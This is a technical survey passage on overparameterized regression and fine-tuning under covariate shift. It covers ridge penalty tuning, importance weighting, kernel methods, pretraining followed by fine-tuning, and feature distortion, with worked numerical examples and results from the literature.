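In the limit of infinite width, they prove in Proposition 6.1 that the best penalty doesn't depend on the shift, provided the overall scale stays the same. An infinitely wide network behaves like linear ridge regression with penalty γ_eff = γ/b² + ω, and the paper's signal is random with equal variance in every direction, so this is Proposition 3 in another form. The best effective penalty equals the noise variance, which gives

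γ = b²(v² − ω), with a target error of avg[τm].

The best explicit penalty γ is negative whenever the noise variance is below the built-in penalty ω, which is about 0.36 for ReLU features here. With a noise variance of 0.1, as in the earlier α = 2 example, the best γ is about −0.066. Changing γ from zero to this value lowers the infinitely wide network's error from 0.109 to 0.079 on the source, from 0.162 to 0.116 on the harder target, and from 0.073 to 0.055 on the easier one.

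When noise is high, tuning the penalty also makes the error lower on the easy target than on the hard one again. In the earlier α = 4 example with four input dimensions per training example and a noise variance of 4, the infinitely wide interpolator had an error of 1.73 on the easy target and 1.23 on the hard one. With the best penalty, about 0.91, the errors fall to 0.83 and 0.99.

### Tuning for the target without its labels

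The most direct way to choose the penalty is to use labelled target data. When only unlabelled target inputs are available, *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) uses a model's predictions as substitute labels to choose it. Its guarantees cover only pure covariate shift, because under other shifts the source labels may be of little use for predicting target labels.

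Another option is to reweight the source validation data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. This method multiplies each held-out example's error by the ratio of target to source density at that input. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target error for large samples.

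Reweighting held-out source examples only works if the source data include inputs like those in the target. In the running example, the tail part of a source input has a squared length of about 10, compared with about 10,000 for an input from the target that varies equally in every direction. No practical number of held-out source examples would include one from that region, so we could not use the weights to find that the best penalty is 33 rather than −4.

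## Weighting the training examples to match the target

The density ratios that correct a validation error can also go into training. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by

w(x) = (target density at x) / (source density at x),

so that inputs common on the target count for more. Averaged over the source distribution, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on the target, which makes this the classical remedy for covariate shift.

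Weighting works best for models too simple to represent the true relation. As Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, such a model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. If the label is the cube of a normally distributed reading, as in the earlier example, and the reading's variance is 1 on the source and 1/2 on the target, the best slope is 3 on the source and 1.5 on the target. The weight is √2·exp(−x²/2), which is 1.41 for a reading of 0 and 0.19 for a reading of 2. With enough examples, weighted least squares finds a slope near 1.5, while unweighted least squares finds one near 3, which adds about 1.1 to the target error. If the true relation were linear, both methods would converge to the same slope, and unweighted fitting would already converge at the best possible rate.

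### Why weights leave the interpolator unchanged

An interpolating model makes no errors on its training examples, so the weights have nothing to trade off. For squared error and positive weights w_1, …, w_n, the weighted loss is

w_1(y_1 − x_1ᵀb)² + … + w_n(y_n − x_nᵀb)².

Three steps show that gradient descent from zero reaches the same coefficients for any such weights, provided it drives this loss to zero:

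1. The loss is zero only if every term is zero, so the exact fits are the solutions of Xb = y whatever the weights.
2. The weights change the combination of training inputs that each gradient step adds to b, but b still never leaves the span of those inputs.
3. That span contains only one exact fit. The difference between two exact fits is at right angles to every training input, and if it also lies in their span, it must be zero.

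The minimum-norm interpolator is the only exact fit in the span of the training examples. In the cube example, if the reading is a head direction of the running example, the interpolator's slope is about 2.7 under any positive weights, 9 percent below the source slope of 3. The interpolator uses the tail directions to fit the straight line's errors, as it does with label noise.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM (empirical risk minimisation) means ordinary unweighted training. They allow the weights to change at every step, as in methods that keep raising the weights of the groups with the highest loss. If the training loss goes to zero, the final coefficients depend on the training data and the starting point but not on the weights. The loss goes to zero if the inputs are linearly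 independent, the weights settle at positive values and the steps are small enough.

The same paper extends the result to very wide neural networks trained with squared error, which stay close to linear models throughout training. As the width grows, the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions goes to zero. The argument does not cover networks whose features change substantially during training.

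### Classifiers and the shape of the loss

Byrd and Lipton had already observed the effect in ordinary classifiers. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation remained. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in their random initialization. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine runs, which vary less than single runs.

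The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, but with the most extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Discarding examples from one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect. Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, and the proof above excludes zero weights because each one removes an equation that the fit must satisfy. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also finds that the effect of weighting fades during training.

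These experiments weighted examples by class, which corrects for label shift, a change in how common each class is. They also used the cross-entropy loss, which has no exact minimum when the model can separate the classes. The loss keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so only their direction can converge. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows formally that, for linear classifiers, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the weights.

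The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. An example's margin z is its prediction multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, and for large margins the loss is close to e^(−z). Since

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)),

a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. As the margins grow without limit, this fixed reduction stops mattering.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) replaces the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/z, where z is the margin. Weighting an example by w then has the same effect as dividing its margin by w, rather than subtracting a constant from it, and this effect persists however large the margins become. The limiting classifier minimises the sum of w_i/z_i over coefficient vectors of length 1 that classify every training example correctly.

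One test of this uses two clusters of inputs, one per class, with τ majority examples for every minority example in training and equal numbers in testing. Here τ is the imbalance, not a target variance. A minority weight of about τ³ gives an error bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of minority examples, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. The classical weight would be τ. The cube arises because training examples in very high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so minimising the sum of w_i/z_i, where w_i is an example's weight and z_i its margin, makes each margin proportional to the cube root of its weight. With τ = 8, a weight of 8 only doubles the minority margins. A weight of 512 makes them eight times as large, which compensates for having an eighth as many examples.

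In the paper's neural-network experiments, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 percent in test accuracy. Those experiments tested label shift and shifts between subgroups, so they are only indirect evidence about covariate shift. The remedy also has no direct counterpart for squared error, where a model can fit the data exactly with finite parameters.

### What a ridge penalty or early stopping restores

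With a positive ridge penalty, the model no longer fits the labels exactly and the weights matter again. Minimising the weighted squared error plus γ‖b‖² gives

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + γW⁻¹)⁻¹y,

where W is the diagonal matrix of weights. Each example has its own penalty, γ/w_i, and all of these vanish as γ goes to zero.

In the running example, the tail already adds about S = 10 to every diagonal entry. The head coefficients are therefore those of a weighted regression in which example i has an effective weight of

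1/(S + γ/w_i).

The built-in penalty S is the same for every example, so it dilutes the differences between the weights. Suppose half the examples have a weight of 1.9 and the other half 0.1, a ratio of 19. The same approximation as before gives these values:

| Ridge penalty γ | Ratio of effective weights | Head signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 21% |
| 100 | 16 | 54% |
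| 1,000 | 18.7 | 91% |

A penalty strong enough to restore most of the intended weighting also removes more than half of the head signal. Zhai and colleagues prove a related limit for wide networks. If a penalised, weighted network still has a training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted, unpenalised training by at most a constant times √ε. The penalty therefore has to worsen the training fit noticeably before the weighting can change the predictions much. Their theorem covers only test inputs of length at most 1, and in a linear model the possible difference grows with input length.

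Early stopping has a similar effect, because gradient descent fits heavily weighted examples first. If we ignore the head in the running example, the unfitted part of label i shrinks like e^(−S·w_i·t), where t is the total step length. When 37 percent of the label is unfitted for an example with weight 1, only 2 percent is unfitted for an example with weight 4. When t is ten times as large, less than 0.01 percent is unfitted for both. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training in real applications, even with early stopping.

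### Weighted kernel regression in high dimensions

In *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) study weighted kernel ridge regression when the sample size and input dimension grow in proportion. The kernel's curvature adds a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as the nonlinear remainders did in random-features regression. The weights add a further γ/w_i to the i-th diagonal entry.

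Suitable weights can lower their bound on the variance. But their example divides all the weights by a large constant, which has the same effect as a larger ridge penalty and doesn't favour any input over another. Near interpolation, their bound on the bias has a part that depends on the weights and vanishes with the penalty, plus a part that depends only on the shift and stays at a constant level.

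That constant is roughly the average squared length of the target inputs in the kernel's feature space. For a true function of norm 1, predicting zero everywhere has a squared error no larger than this, so the bound does not show that the near-interpolator learns anything. If the penalty falls at a suitable rate as n grows, a second bound on the bias goes to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have only upper bounds, which cannot show that one weighting has a lower error than another.

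### When kernel regression needs weights

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) find a condition under which ridge regression needs no weights at all. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, they first assume that the density ratio never exceeds some number ρ_max. Unweighted kernel ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty then has the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor. For a kernel with D features, the error is of order

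v² ρ_max D log(n)/n.

A bounded ratio works because it limits the target variance in every direction to at most ρ_max times the source variance, so the target cannot vary strongly where the source hardly varies. It also limits the excess risk of any model, including the interpolator, on the target to at most ρ_max times its excess risk on the source. If overfitting is benign on the source and ρ_max stays bounded as n grows, it is therefore also benign on the target.

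The optimality result does not cover interpolation, because it requires a ridge penalty of at least 10 times the largest squared length of an input in feature space. Inputs in the running example typically have squared length 20, so the penalty would have to be at least 200, and the fit would miss about two thirds of the head signal.

Within the range the theorem allows, larger shifts can require weaker penalties. If the kernel's eigenvalues on the target fall like 1/i², an eightfold increase in ρ_max halves the recommended penalty and quadruples the error bound. Ma and colleagues also show that capping the norm of the fitted function at the norm of the true function can fail badly under a large shift. For some problems in which ρ_max grows like n^(2/3), the worst-case error of the capped fit does not go to zero as n grows, while that of ridge regression falls roughly like n^(−2/9).

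When the ratio is unbounded, Ma and colleagues weight the training examples by it. They assume that its mean square on the source is at most some finite number V², and they cap each weight at √(nV²) so that a few examples don't dominate the fit. With a suitable positive penalty, this method also achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, for kernels with bounded eigenfunctions. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to other losses, including those for quantile regression and classification. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) considers a broader family of regularised kernel methods.

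Density ratios can exaggerate a shift in high dimensions. Ma and colleagues give the example of a single normal input with variance 0.9 on the source and 1 on the target. Its density ratio is unbounded, but V² is only about 1.006. V² multiplies across independent inputs, so it is about 500 for 1,000 such inputs and about 10²⁷ for 10,000. The interpolator's excess risk rises by only 11 percent in every case, because each target variance is 1/0.9 times the source variance. V² is infinite if any normal input's variance is at least twice as large on the target as on the source. Mallinar and colleagues prefer variance ratios because these measure how the scale of each feature changes, whereas density ratios describe the shift in the distribution as a whole.

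### Using the target covariance directly

Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, adapt the fitted coefficients to the target instead of weighting the examples. When the source sample covariance and the target covariance share eigenvectors, their method starts from ordinary least squares and multiplies the coefficient in direction i by

1 − c/√τ_i, or by zero if this is negative,

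where τ_i is again the target variance and c is a tuning parameter. With c = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9 for a target variance of 1 and 0.5 for a target variance of 0.04. Below a target variance of 0.01, the method drops the direction altogether. Principal component regression drops directions with low source variance instead.

Lei and colleagues judge a method by its worst error over all true coefficient vectors up to a given length. Their estimator's worst-case error is within 25 percent of the lowest possible if the covariances share eigenvectors or the target inputs vary along only one direction. In one example, the worst-case error of the best ridge regression is larger by a factor that grows as d^(1/4) with the dimension d. If the coefficients are instead independent normal draws with equal variance, ordinary ridge regression is optimal on average for any target, which agrees with the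 earlier result on tuning.

The method uses density ratios only when the true relation is not linear. In that case, it starts from weighted least squares and shrinks the result. The ratios are estimated with a model trained to tell target inputs from source inputs. If the two kinds are equally common and the model gives an input an 80 percent chance of coming from the target, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

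The guarantees are of little use for overparameterized models. The theory requires many more unlabelled target inputs than dimensions, which would mean well over 10,000 in the running example. The experiments used 2,000 training examples in only 50 dimensions. With fewer training examples than dimensions, the true coefficient vector could lie at right angles to every training input. If the target inputs vary equally in every direction, no method can then have a lower worst-case error than always predicting zero.

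On that target, the shrinkage rule multiplies every coefficient by the same number. In the running example, where the noise variance is 0.1 and the squared signal size is 1, the best multiplier for the interpolator is about 0.49. It lowers the excess risk from 1.02 to 0.56, still well above the 0.21 that the best ridge penalty gives.

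## Pretraining on source data and fine-tuning on target data

The methods so far fit their coefficients to source labels alone. If some labelled target examples are available as well, a common approach is to pretrain a model on the source data and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on the target data. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, analyse this approach for stochastic gradient descent. Starting from zero, the method goes once through M source examples and then once through N target examples, and after each example it updates the coefficients b:

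b ← b + η x (y − xᵀb),

where η is the step size.

A single pass does not fit the training data exactly, even when the model has far more coefficients than examples. Each step removes a fraction η‖x‖² of the error on the example it uses, where η is the step size and x is the input. Under the paper's main theorem, this fraction averages at most about a twelfth for normally distributed inputs, and each example is used only once. The step sizes therefore regularize the model, much as a ridge penalty or early stopping would.

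The step size starts at η_S for the source data and halves after every M/ln M examples. It then restarts at η_T for the target data and halves after every N/ln N examples. (The printed formula gives the intervals as ln M and ln N, but the proofs require the longer ones.) Because of this decay, the error depends on the effective sample sizes M′ = M/ln M and N′ = N/ln N. For example, if M = 10,000, then M′ is about 1,086.

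### Two effective dimensions

Theorem 3.1 covers any pair of covariances, but it is easiest to read when source and target share eigenvectors, with variances λ_i and τ_i as before. Up to constants,

variance ≲ v² (D_S/M′ + D_T/N′).

D_T is the effective dimension of the target data. It counts the directions that fine-tuning can learn, which are those with τ_i of at least 1/(η_T N′), and adds a smaller amount for each of the others:

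D_T = (number of learnable directions) + (η_T N′)² · (sum of τ_i² over the others).

D_S measures the noise that pretraining leaves behind. Fine-tuning reduces the coefficient error in direction i to a fraction p_i of its earlier size, roughly e^(−2η_T N′τ_i). Then

D_S = (sum of p_i² τ_i/λ_i over directions with λ_i ≥ 1/(η_S M′)) + (η_S M′)² · (sum of p_i² λ_iτ_i over the others).

Without target data, every p_i is 1. D_S/M′ then has the same form as the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator, with M′ in place of n and 1/η_S in place of the tail sum S. For normal inputs, the step-size limit keeps 1/η_S above twelve times the total source variance, so one pass always shrinks the coefficients more than interpolation does. In the running example without a shift, 1/η_S would be at least 240, whereas S is 10.

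The main part of the bias is the sum of τ_i(p_i m_iβ_i)², which comes from signal that both phases miss. Here m_i ≈ e^(−2η_S M′λ_i) is the fraction of the coefficient that pretraining misses. The bound also contains terms for signal the model has not yet fit, which disturbs the updates like label noise.

Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound with the same two effective dimensions in the variance. The upper and lower bounds on the total error agree up to constants if the covariances share eigenvectors and the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. The second condition means that the label variance due to the signal on the source, and that due to the signal still missing on the target after pretraining, are each at most a constant times v². The constants in the variance bounds are far apart, at least 8 in the upper bound and 1/400 in the lower, so the bounds are more informative about how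 the error scales than about its size.

### How many source examples replace the target data

Wu and colleagues use these bounds to ask how many source examples pretraining needs, without any fine-tuning, to match training on N target examples from scratch. For normally distributed inputs, Theorem 4.1 states that it is enough to have

M′ ≥ (4/3) · ρ · N′²/D_T,

where ρ is the largest ratio τ_i/λ_i among the directions that the N target examples could teach. The target excess risk is then at most a constant times that of training on the target data, multiplied by 1 plus three times the signal-to-noise ratio on the source. The theorem assumes shared eigenvectors, normal label noise, more than 100 target examples and the best step size for each method.

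The square comes from two requirements on the step size, η_S. Pretraining adds noise of at most about η_S v² times the total target variance, so matching the noise level of N target examples may require η_S of order 1/N′. Learning the same directions also requires the total step length, η_S M′, to be of order N′. Together these give M′ of order N′².

This number is sufficient but often far more than necessary. With N′ = 1,000, D_T = 10 and no shift, the theorem requires 133,000 effective source examples, although 1,000 would be enough. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee when the source hardly varies along a direction that matters on the target, because ρ is then very large.

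Fine-tuning relaxes this last condition. In Theorem 4.2, ρ no longer includes the directions with the largest target variances, since a few target examples are enough to learn those. The source only needs to cover the directions of intermediate target variance, and there are fewer of these when fine-tuning uses more target examples.

### An example where both data sets are needed

Wu and colleagues construct a problem in which pretraining followed by fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than either phase alone. The problem depends on the excess risk E that the model has to reach. For E = 0.0001 and a noise variance of 1, it looks like this:

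| Direction | True coefficient | Source variance | Target variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00000001 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 to 201 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Pretraining alone fails in direction 1, where the source has almost no variance and the target has the most. After a million effective source examples with a step size of 1, 96 percent of the squared error in that direction would remain. The paper states that pretraining needs an effective sample size M′ of at least order 1/E², or a hundred million, but its own lower bound on the variance implies a stricter requirement. Once the model has learnt the first coefficient from the source, the noise in that coefficient has a variance of about 10⁸/M′, all of which adds to the target error. Reducing that variance below 0.0001 takes M′ of order 1/E³, or a trillion.

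If the model trains on the target alone, it has to take so many steps to learn the second coefficient that it also fits noise in the other 199 weak directions. The noise error is then about 201/N′, so N′ has to be about two million.

When both data sets are used, pretraining on 10,000 effective source examples is enough to learn the second coefficient. Fine-tuning then uses a step size of 0.0001 on 184,000 effective target examples. The total step length is enough to learn the first coefficient, whose direction has a target variance of 1, but too short to fit much noise in the weak directions. The formulas give a noise error of about 0.00004 from fine-tuning and less than 0.000001 from pretraining.

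| Method | Effective source examples | Effective target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | about 1,000,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Target data only | 0 | about 2,000,000 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 10,000 | 184,000 |

These counts are calculated with the unspecified constants set to 1. The saving over target data alone is about tenfold here, and it grows as E falls. For E = 0.01, the same calculation gives 2,100 target examples for the second method and a total of 1,020 for the third, because a logarithmic factor cancels most of the gain.

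The construction also depends on the 199 weak directions carrying no signal. Pretraining could not have learnt a signal in those directions because the source has no variance there, and fine-tuning would have missed most of it because the step size is small.

The paper's simulations vary the mismatch more gradually. They use 200 input dimensions, with target variances that fall as i^(−1.5) and source variances that fall as i^(−2). Wu and colleagues created a shift by reversing the order of the k largest source variances, which made the target variance in the first direction k² times the source variance. They then fine-tuned a model pretrained on 5,000 source examples.

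With k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on the target. With k = 10, pretraining alone was clearly worse, but fine-tuning on a small number of target examples was enough to match training on the target. With k = 20, fine-tuning needed almost as many target examples as training from scratch. These simulations used 25 times as many source examples as dimensions, so they provide little evidence about overparameterized models.

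### Fitting both data sets exactly

The simplest way for an interpolating model to use target data as well as source data is to pool the two data sets and take the minimum-norm interpolator of all the examples. In *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, Song, Gu and colleagues derive the target error of this pooled interpolator in the proportional limit, with more input dimensions than examples. Weighting the source and target examples differently would not change the fit, for the reason given in the previous section.

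Kim and colleagues analyse an interpolating form of fine-tuning. They first compute the minimum-norm interpolator of the source data, β̂_S. They then choose the coefficient vector closest to β̂_S among all those that fit the target labels exactly. Gradient descent on the target data converges to the same solution if it starts from β̂_S, because its steps lie in the span of the target inputs.

Both papers work out the case where all source and target variances are 1. Let n_S and n_T be the numbers of source and target examples and d the input dimension. The pooled interpolator has a bias of (1 − n/d)‖β‖² and a variance of v² n/(d − n), where n = n_S + n_T. With 600 dimensions, 100 target examples and 300 source examples, the formulas give:

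| Interpolator | Bias divided by ‖β‖² | Variance divided by v² |
|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Pooled data | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Source first, then target | 0.42 | 1.03 |

Source data reduce the bias and increase the variance. Pooling therefore helps only if the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/v² exceeds 3.6, and the two-step method helps only if it exceeds 2. Below these values the extra data make the predictions worse, even though source and target are identical here. This happens because an interpolating model has to fit the noise in every example, and pooling brings the number of examples closer to the number of dimensions. At a ratio of 1, predicting zero for every input is more accurate than all three interpolators.

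The two-step method also tolerates a change in the true coefficients better than pooling does. Such a change is a regression shift rather than a covariate shift. Let δ be the difference between the source and target coefficients. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, pooling beats using the target data alone only if ‖δ‖² is below 19 percent of ‖β‖², while the limit for the two-step method is 60 percent. These limits would be different with fewer source examples. For the pooled interpolator, Song and colleagues show how to estimate from the data whether adding the source will help.

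### When a covariate shift makes pooling better

To isolate the effect of covariate shift, Song and colleagues keep every target variance at 1 and give half of the source directions a variance of f and the other half a variance of 1/f. For this target, the variance in their theorem reduces to

v² · [n_T + g(d − n_S)]/(d − n_S − n_T),

where g solves fg/(1 + fg) + g/(f + g) = 2n_S/d. With 600 dimensions, 100 target examples and f = 4, the values are:

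| Source examples | Variance without a shift | Variance with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 v² | 0.80 v² |
| 300 | 2.0 v² | 2.0 v² |
| 400 | 5.0 v² | 6.7 v² |

The shift helps when the number of source examples is less than half the number of dimensions and hurts when it is greater. With few source examples, the interpolator can fit most of their noise in the high-variance half of the directions, where small coefficients are enough. Once the source examples outnumber those directions, it has to fit the remaining noise in the low-variance half, which takes large coefficients and so causes large errors on a target that varies equally in every direction.

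The paper states this result for the total error without restricting the signal, but the result holds only if the signal has no preferred direction, as in the paper's simulations. The bias is then (1 − n/d)‖β‖² with or without the shift, which is 0.50 ‖β‖² for 200 source examples. With the same number of examples, the shift raises the bias to 0.69 ‖β‖² if the whole signal lies in the low-variance half and lowers it to 0.31 ‖β‖² if the whole signal lies in the high-variance half. When there is little label noise, where the signal lies therefore matters more than the number of source examples.

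Pooling also isn't necessarily worthwhile just because its variance is lower with the shift than without it. With 200 source examples and a signal with no preferred direction, the pooled interpolator beats the target-only one if the signal-to-noise ratio is above 1.8 with the shift, or 2.4 without it. With 400 source examples, the threshold is 9.7 with the shift and 7.2 without it.

The paper's theory assumes that all source and target variances lie within fixed bounds. Overfitting is tempered in this setting, so the results show which of several sizeable errors is smallest.

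### What exact fine-tuning can repair

In the benign setting, a small target sample may do very little for the interpolator. The coefficient error after the two-step method is

(I − P_T)(β̂_S − β) + (noise from the target labels),

where P_T projects onto the span of the target inputs. Fine-tuning removes the part of the source model's error that lies in this span and leaves the rest untouched.

In the running example, the source model's tail coefficients contain noise from the source data. This noise affects predictions when the target varies equally in every direction, where the excess risk was 9.2 v² + 0.10 ‖β‖². Fine-tuning on a hundred target examples removes only one percent of this error, because the examples span one percent of the 10,010 dimensions, and it adds about 0.01 v² of new noise. A thousand examples would still leave a noise error of about 8.4 v².

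Errors along a few strong target directions are easier to repair. If a single tail direction has a target variance of 100, the noise stored there adds about 0.09 v² to the source model's error. Relearning this coefficient from a hundred target examples reduces the noise error to about 0.01 v². The same distinction appeared in the one-pass analysis, where fine-tuning reduced the error along the directions with the largest target variances, and the error along the others depended on pretraining.

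### Fine-tuning a network with two layers

Exact fine-tuning of a linear model changes its coefficients only within the span of the fine-tuning inputs, so predictions for inputs orthogonal to that span do not change. Fine-tuning a two-layer network can make those predictions worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove this for two-layer linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* and look for the same effect in image classifiers.

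Their setting has three distributions. Pretraining uses a broad data set, fine-tuning uses labelled source data, and the target is a third distribution that supplies no labels. The network's prediction is

cᵀBx,

where the k × d matrix B turns an input into k features and c lists the k coefficients of the last layer. Pretraining supplies B, while c starts at zero or at random values. Linear probing keeps B fixed and trains only c. Full fine-tuning trains both together.

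The gradient of the squared training error with respect to B is

2c(XBᵀc − y)ᵀX.

Every row of this matrix is a combination of training inputs, so fine-tuning changes the features only within the span of those inputs. For an input u orthogonal to all of them, Bu stays the same. But the prediction for u is cᵀBu, and c has adapted to the altered features of the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch feature distortion.

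For example, suppose there are two inputs, x_1 and x_2, whose true coefficients are both 1. Suppose also that pretraining has produced the ideal feature, (x_1 + x_2)/√2, and that the training inputs vary only in x_1. Linear probing then gives this feature a weight of c = √2, which yields the right coefficient for both inputs, even though x_2 never varied in training.

Full fine-tuning from c = 0 increases both c and the weight of x_1 in the feature. With very small steps, the difference between c² and the squared length of the feature weights stays constant, which determines where training ends. The weight of x_1 grows from 0.71 to 1.13, and c grows to 0.88. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training data perfectly. The weight of x_2 stays at 0.71, which gives x_2 a coefficient of 0.62 instead of 1. Stopping earlier would make this coefficient even smaller, because c would still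 be below 0.88.

This error does not involve label noise. The interpolators in earlier sections set the part of the signal outside the span of the training data to zero. Good pretrained features can supply that part, but full fine-tuning loses some of this benefit while fitting the training data.

Theorem 3.3 gives a general lower bound that holds at every point during training:

√(target error) ≥ √τ_min · [ (s/√k) · min(ψ, ψ²/‖β‖)/(1 + ‖β‖)² − q ].

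Here τ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_T, s measures how far the feature space extends outside the training span, and q is the distance between the pretrained and ideal features. The quantity ψ² = |(c_0ᵀc*)² − (c*ᵀc*)²| compares the initial last layer c_0 with the ideal one c*. In the two-input example, with target variances of 1, the lower bound on the target error is 0.059, and the true error is 0.141.

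The bound is vacuous if the pretrained features are poor, since q then exceeds the first term. It also requires the target data to vary outside the span of the training data. When the features are nearly ideal, linear probing has a much lower target error than full fine-tuning. If the features have some error, full fine-tuning has a lower source error, because only fine-tuning can correct the features on the source data.

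### Fitting the last layer first

The lower bound depends on how wrong the last layer is at the start, which suggests training the last layer first, with the features fixed, and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the two-input example, the first stage fits the data exactly with c = √2, so the second changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that the target error is zero when the features are perfect, but linear probing alone would be enough in that case. They have no upper bound on the error for imperfect features.

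They tested the three methods on ten shifts between image data sets. The networks were ResNet-50 classifiers and, for ImageNet, a CLIP vision transformer, all pretrained with methods from 2020 and 2021. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

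Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The gap was largest on DomainNet, where linear probing reached 79.7 percent and full fine-tuning 55.5. The source images there were sketches, and the target images were photographs, clip art and paintings. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely replicate their source data sets. On CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning reached 92.3 percent and linear probing 82.7.

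Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping time by target accuracy, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for linear probing. Ordinary overtraining is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each image in Living-17, a data set of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. Source features moved farther, as predicted, but in the linear theory the features of an input outside the training span would not move at all. The remedy of training the last layer first had a much clearer effect, reducing both distances by a factor of 17 to 19.

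### Later results on feature distortion

Whether training the last layer first prevents distortion seems to depend on how much the new task requires the features to change. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples in which this method led to about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. The paper measures distortion as the error after refitting the last layer to the pretraining task. This error reflects lost information, not just movement of the features.

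This does not contradict the earlier proof, which assumes that the pretrained features are perfect and the last layer alone can fit the data. In the ReLU experiment, linear probing could not bring the test error below a certain level, so later training had to change the features to fit the rest.

Two-timescale training, which uses different learning rates for different parts of the network, caused almost no distortion in the same experiment, although it also fitted the training data almost exactly. The two-input example illustrates this effect. If the feature weights learn at a hundredth of the rate of the last layer, the coefficient of x_2 ends at 0.98 instead of 0.62.

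Preserving the features as fully as possible can hurt classification. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, in an overparameterized two-layer linear model, training the last layer for longer in a first stage makes the features change less afterwards. If they change too little, the features of different classes can remain hard to separate. The length of the first stage therefore needs tuning, and choosing it by source accuracy alone may change the features too much for a shifted target.

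The quality of pretrained features also depends on where in the network they come from. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that linear probes on the final layer of vision transformers do worse when the new data differ from the pretraining data, while probes on intermediate layers decline less. A network may therefore have useful features even if a final-layer probe performs poorly.

Other recent papers apply similar linear models to the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) models pretraining and fine-tuning with a two-layer linear network that learns one task after another. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds an intermediate stage in which the network learns specialized features, which are directions along which neither the pretraining data nor the final fine-tuning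 data vary. The paper proposes mixing some of the intermediate data into pretraining, and finds that a small share can be enough if the intermediate data vary strongly along these directions.

*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to easy fine-tuning examples. In its linear analysis, this stalls training in one direction, which limits overfitting to the new task. Fixed positive weights do not change an interpolator, so the benefit in an overparameterized linear model would depend on stopping training before the fit is exact.

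## Tests on images and neural networks

In a 2024 paper, Mallinar and colleagues tested the linear theory on photographs and then on neural networks. Photographs do not exactly meet the theory's assumptions, such as a linear relation between inputs and labels or shared eigenvectors.

### Linear interpolators on photographs

Mallinar and colleagues fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of dogs and trucks. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. They flipped each training label with a probability between 0 and 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The test images came from CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images degraded at five levels of severity. Gaussian blur lowers the variance of the images, and Gaussian noise adds variance to the tail directions.

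The interpolator classified blurred images more accurately than unaltered ones and noisy images less accurately. The theory predicts both effects from how blur and noise change the input spectrum.

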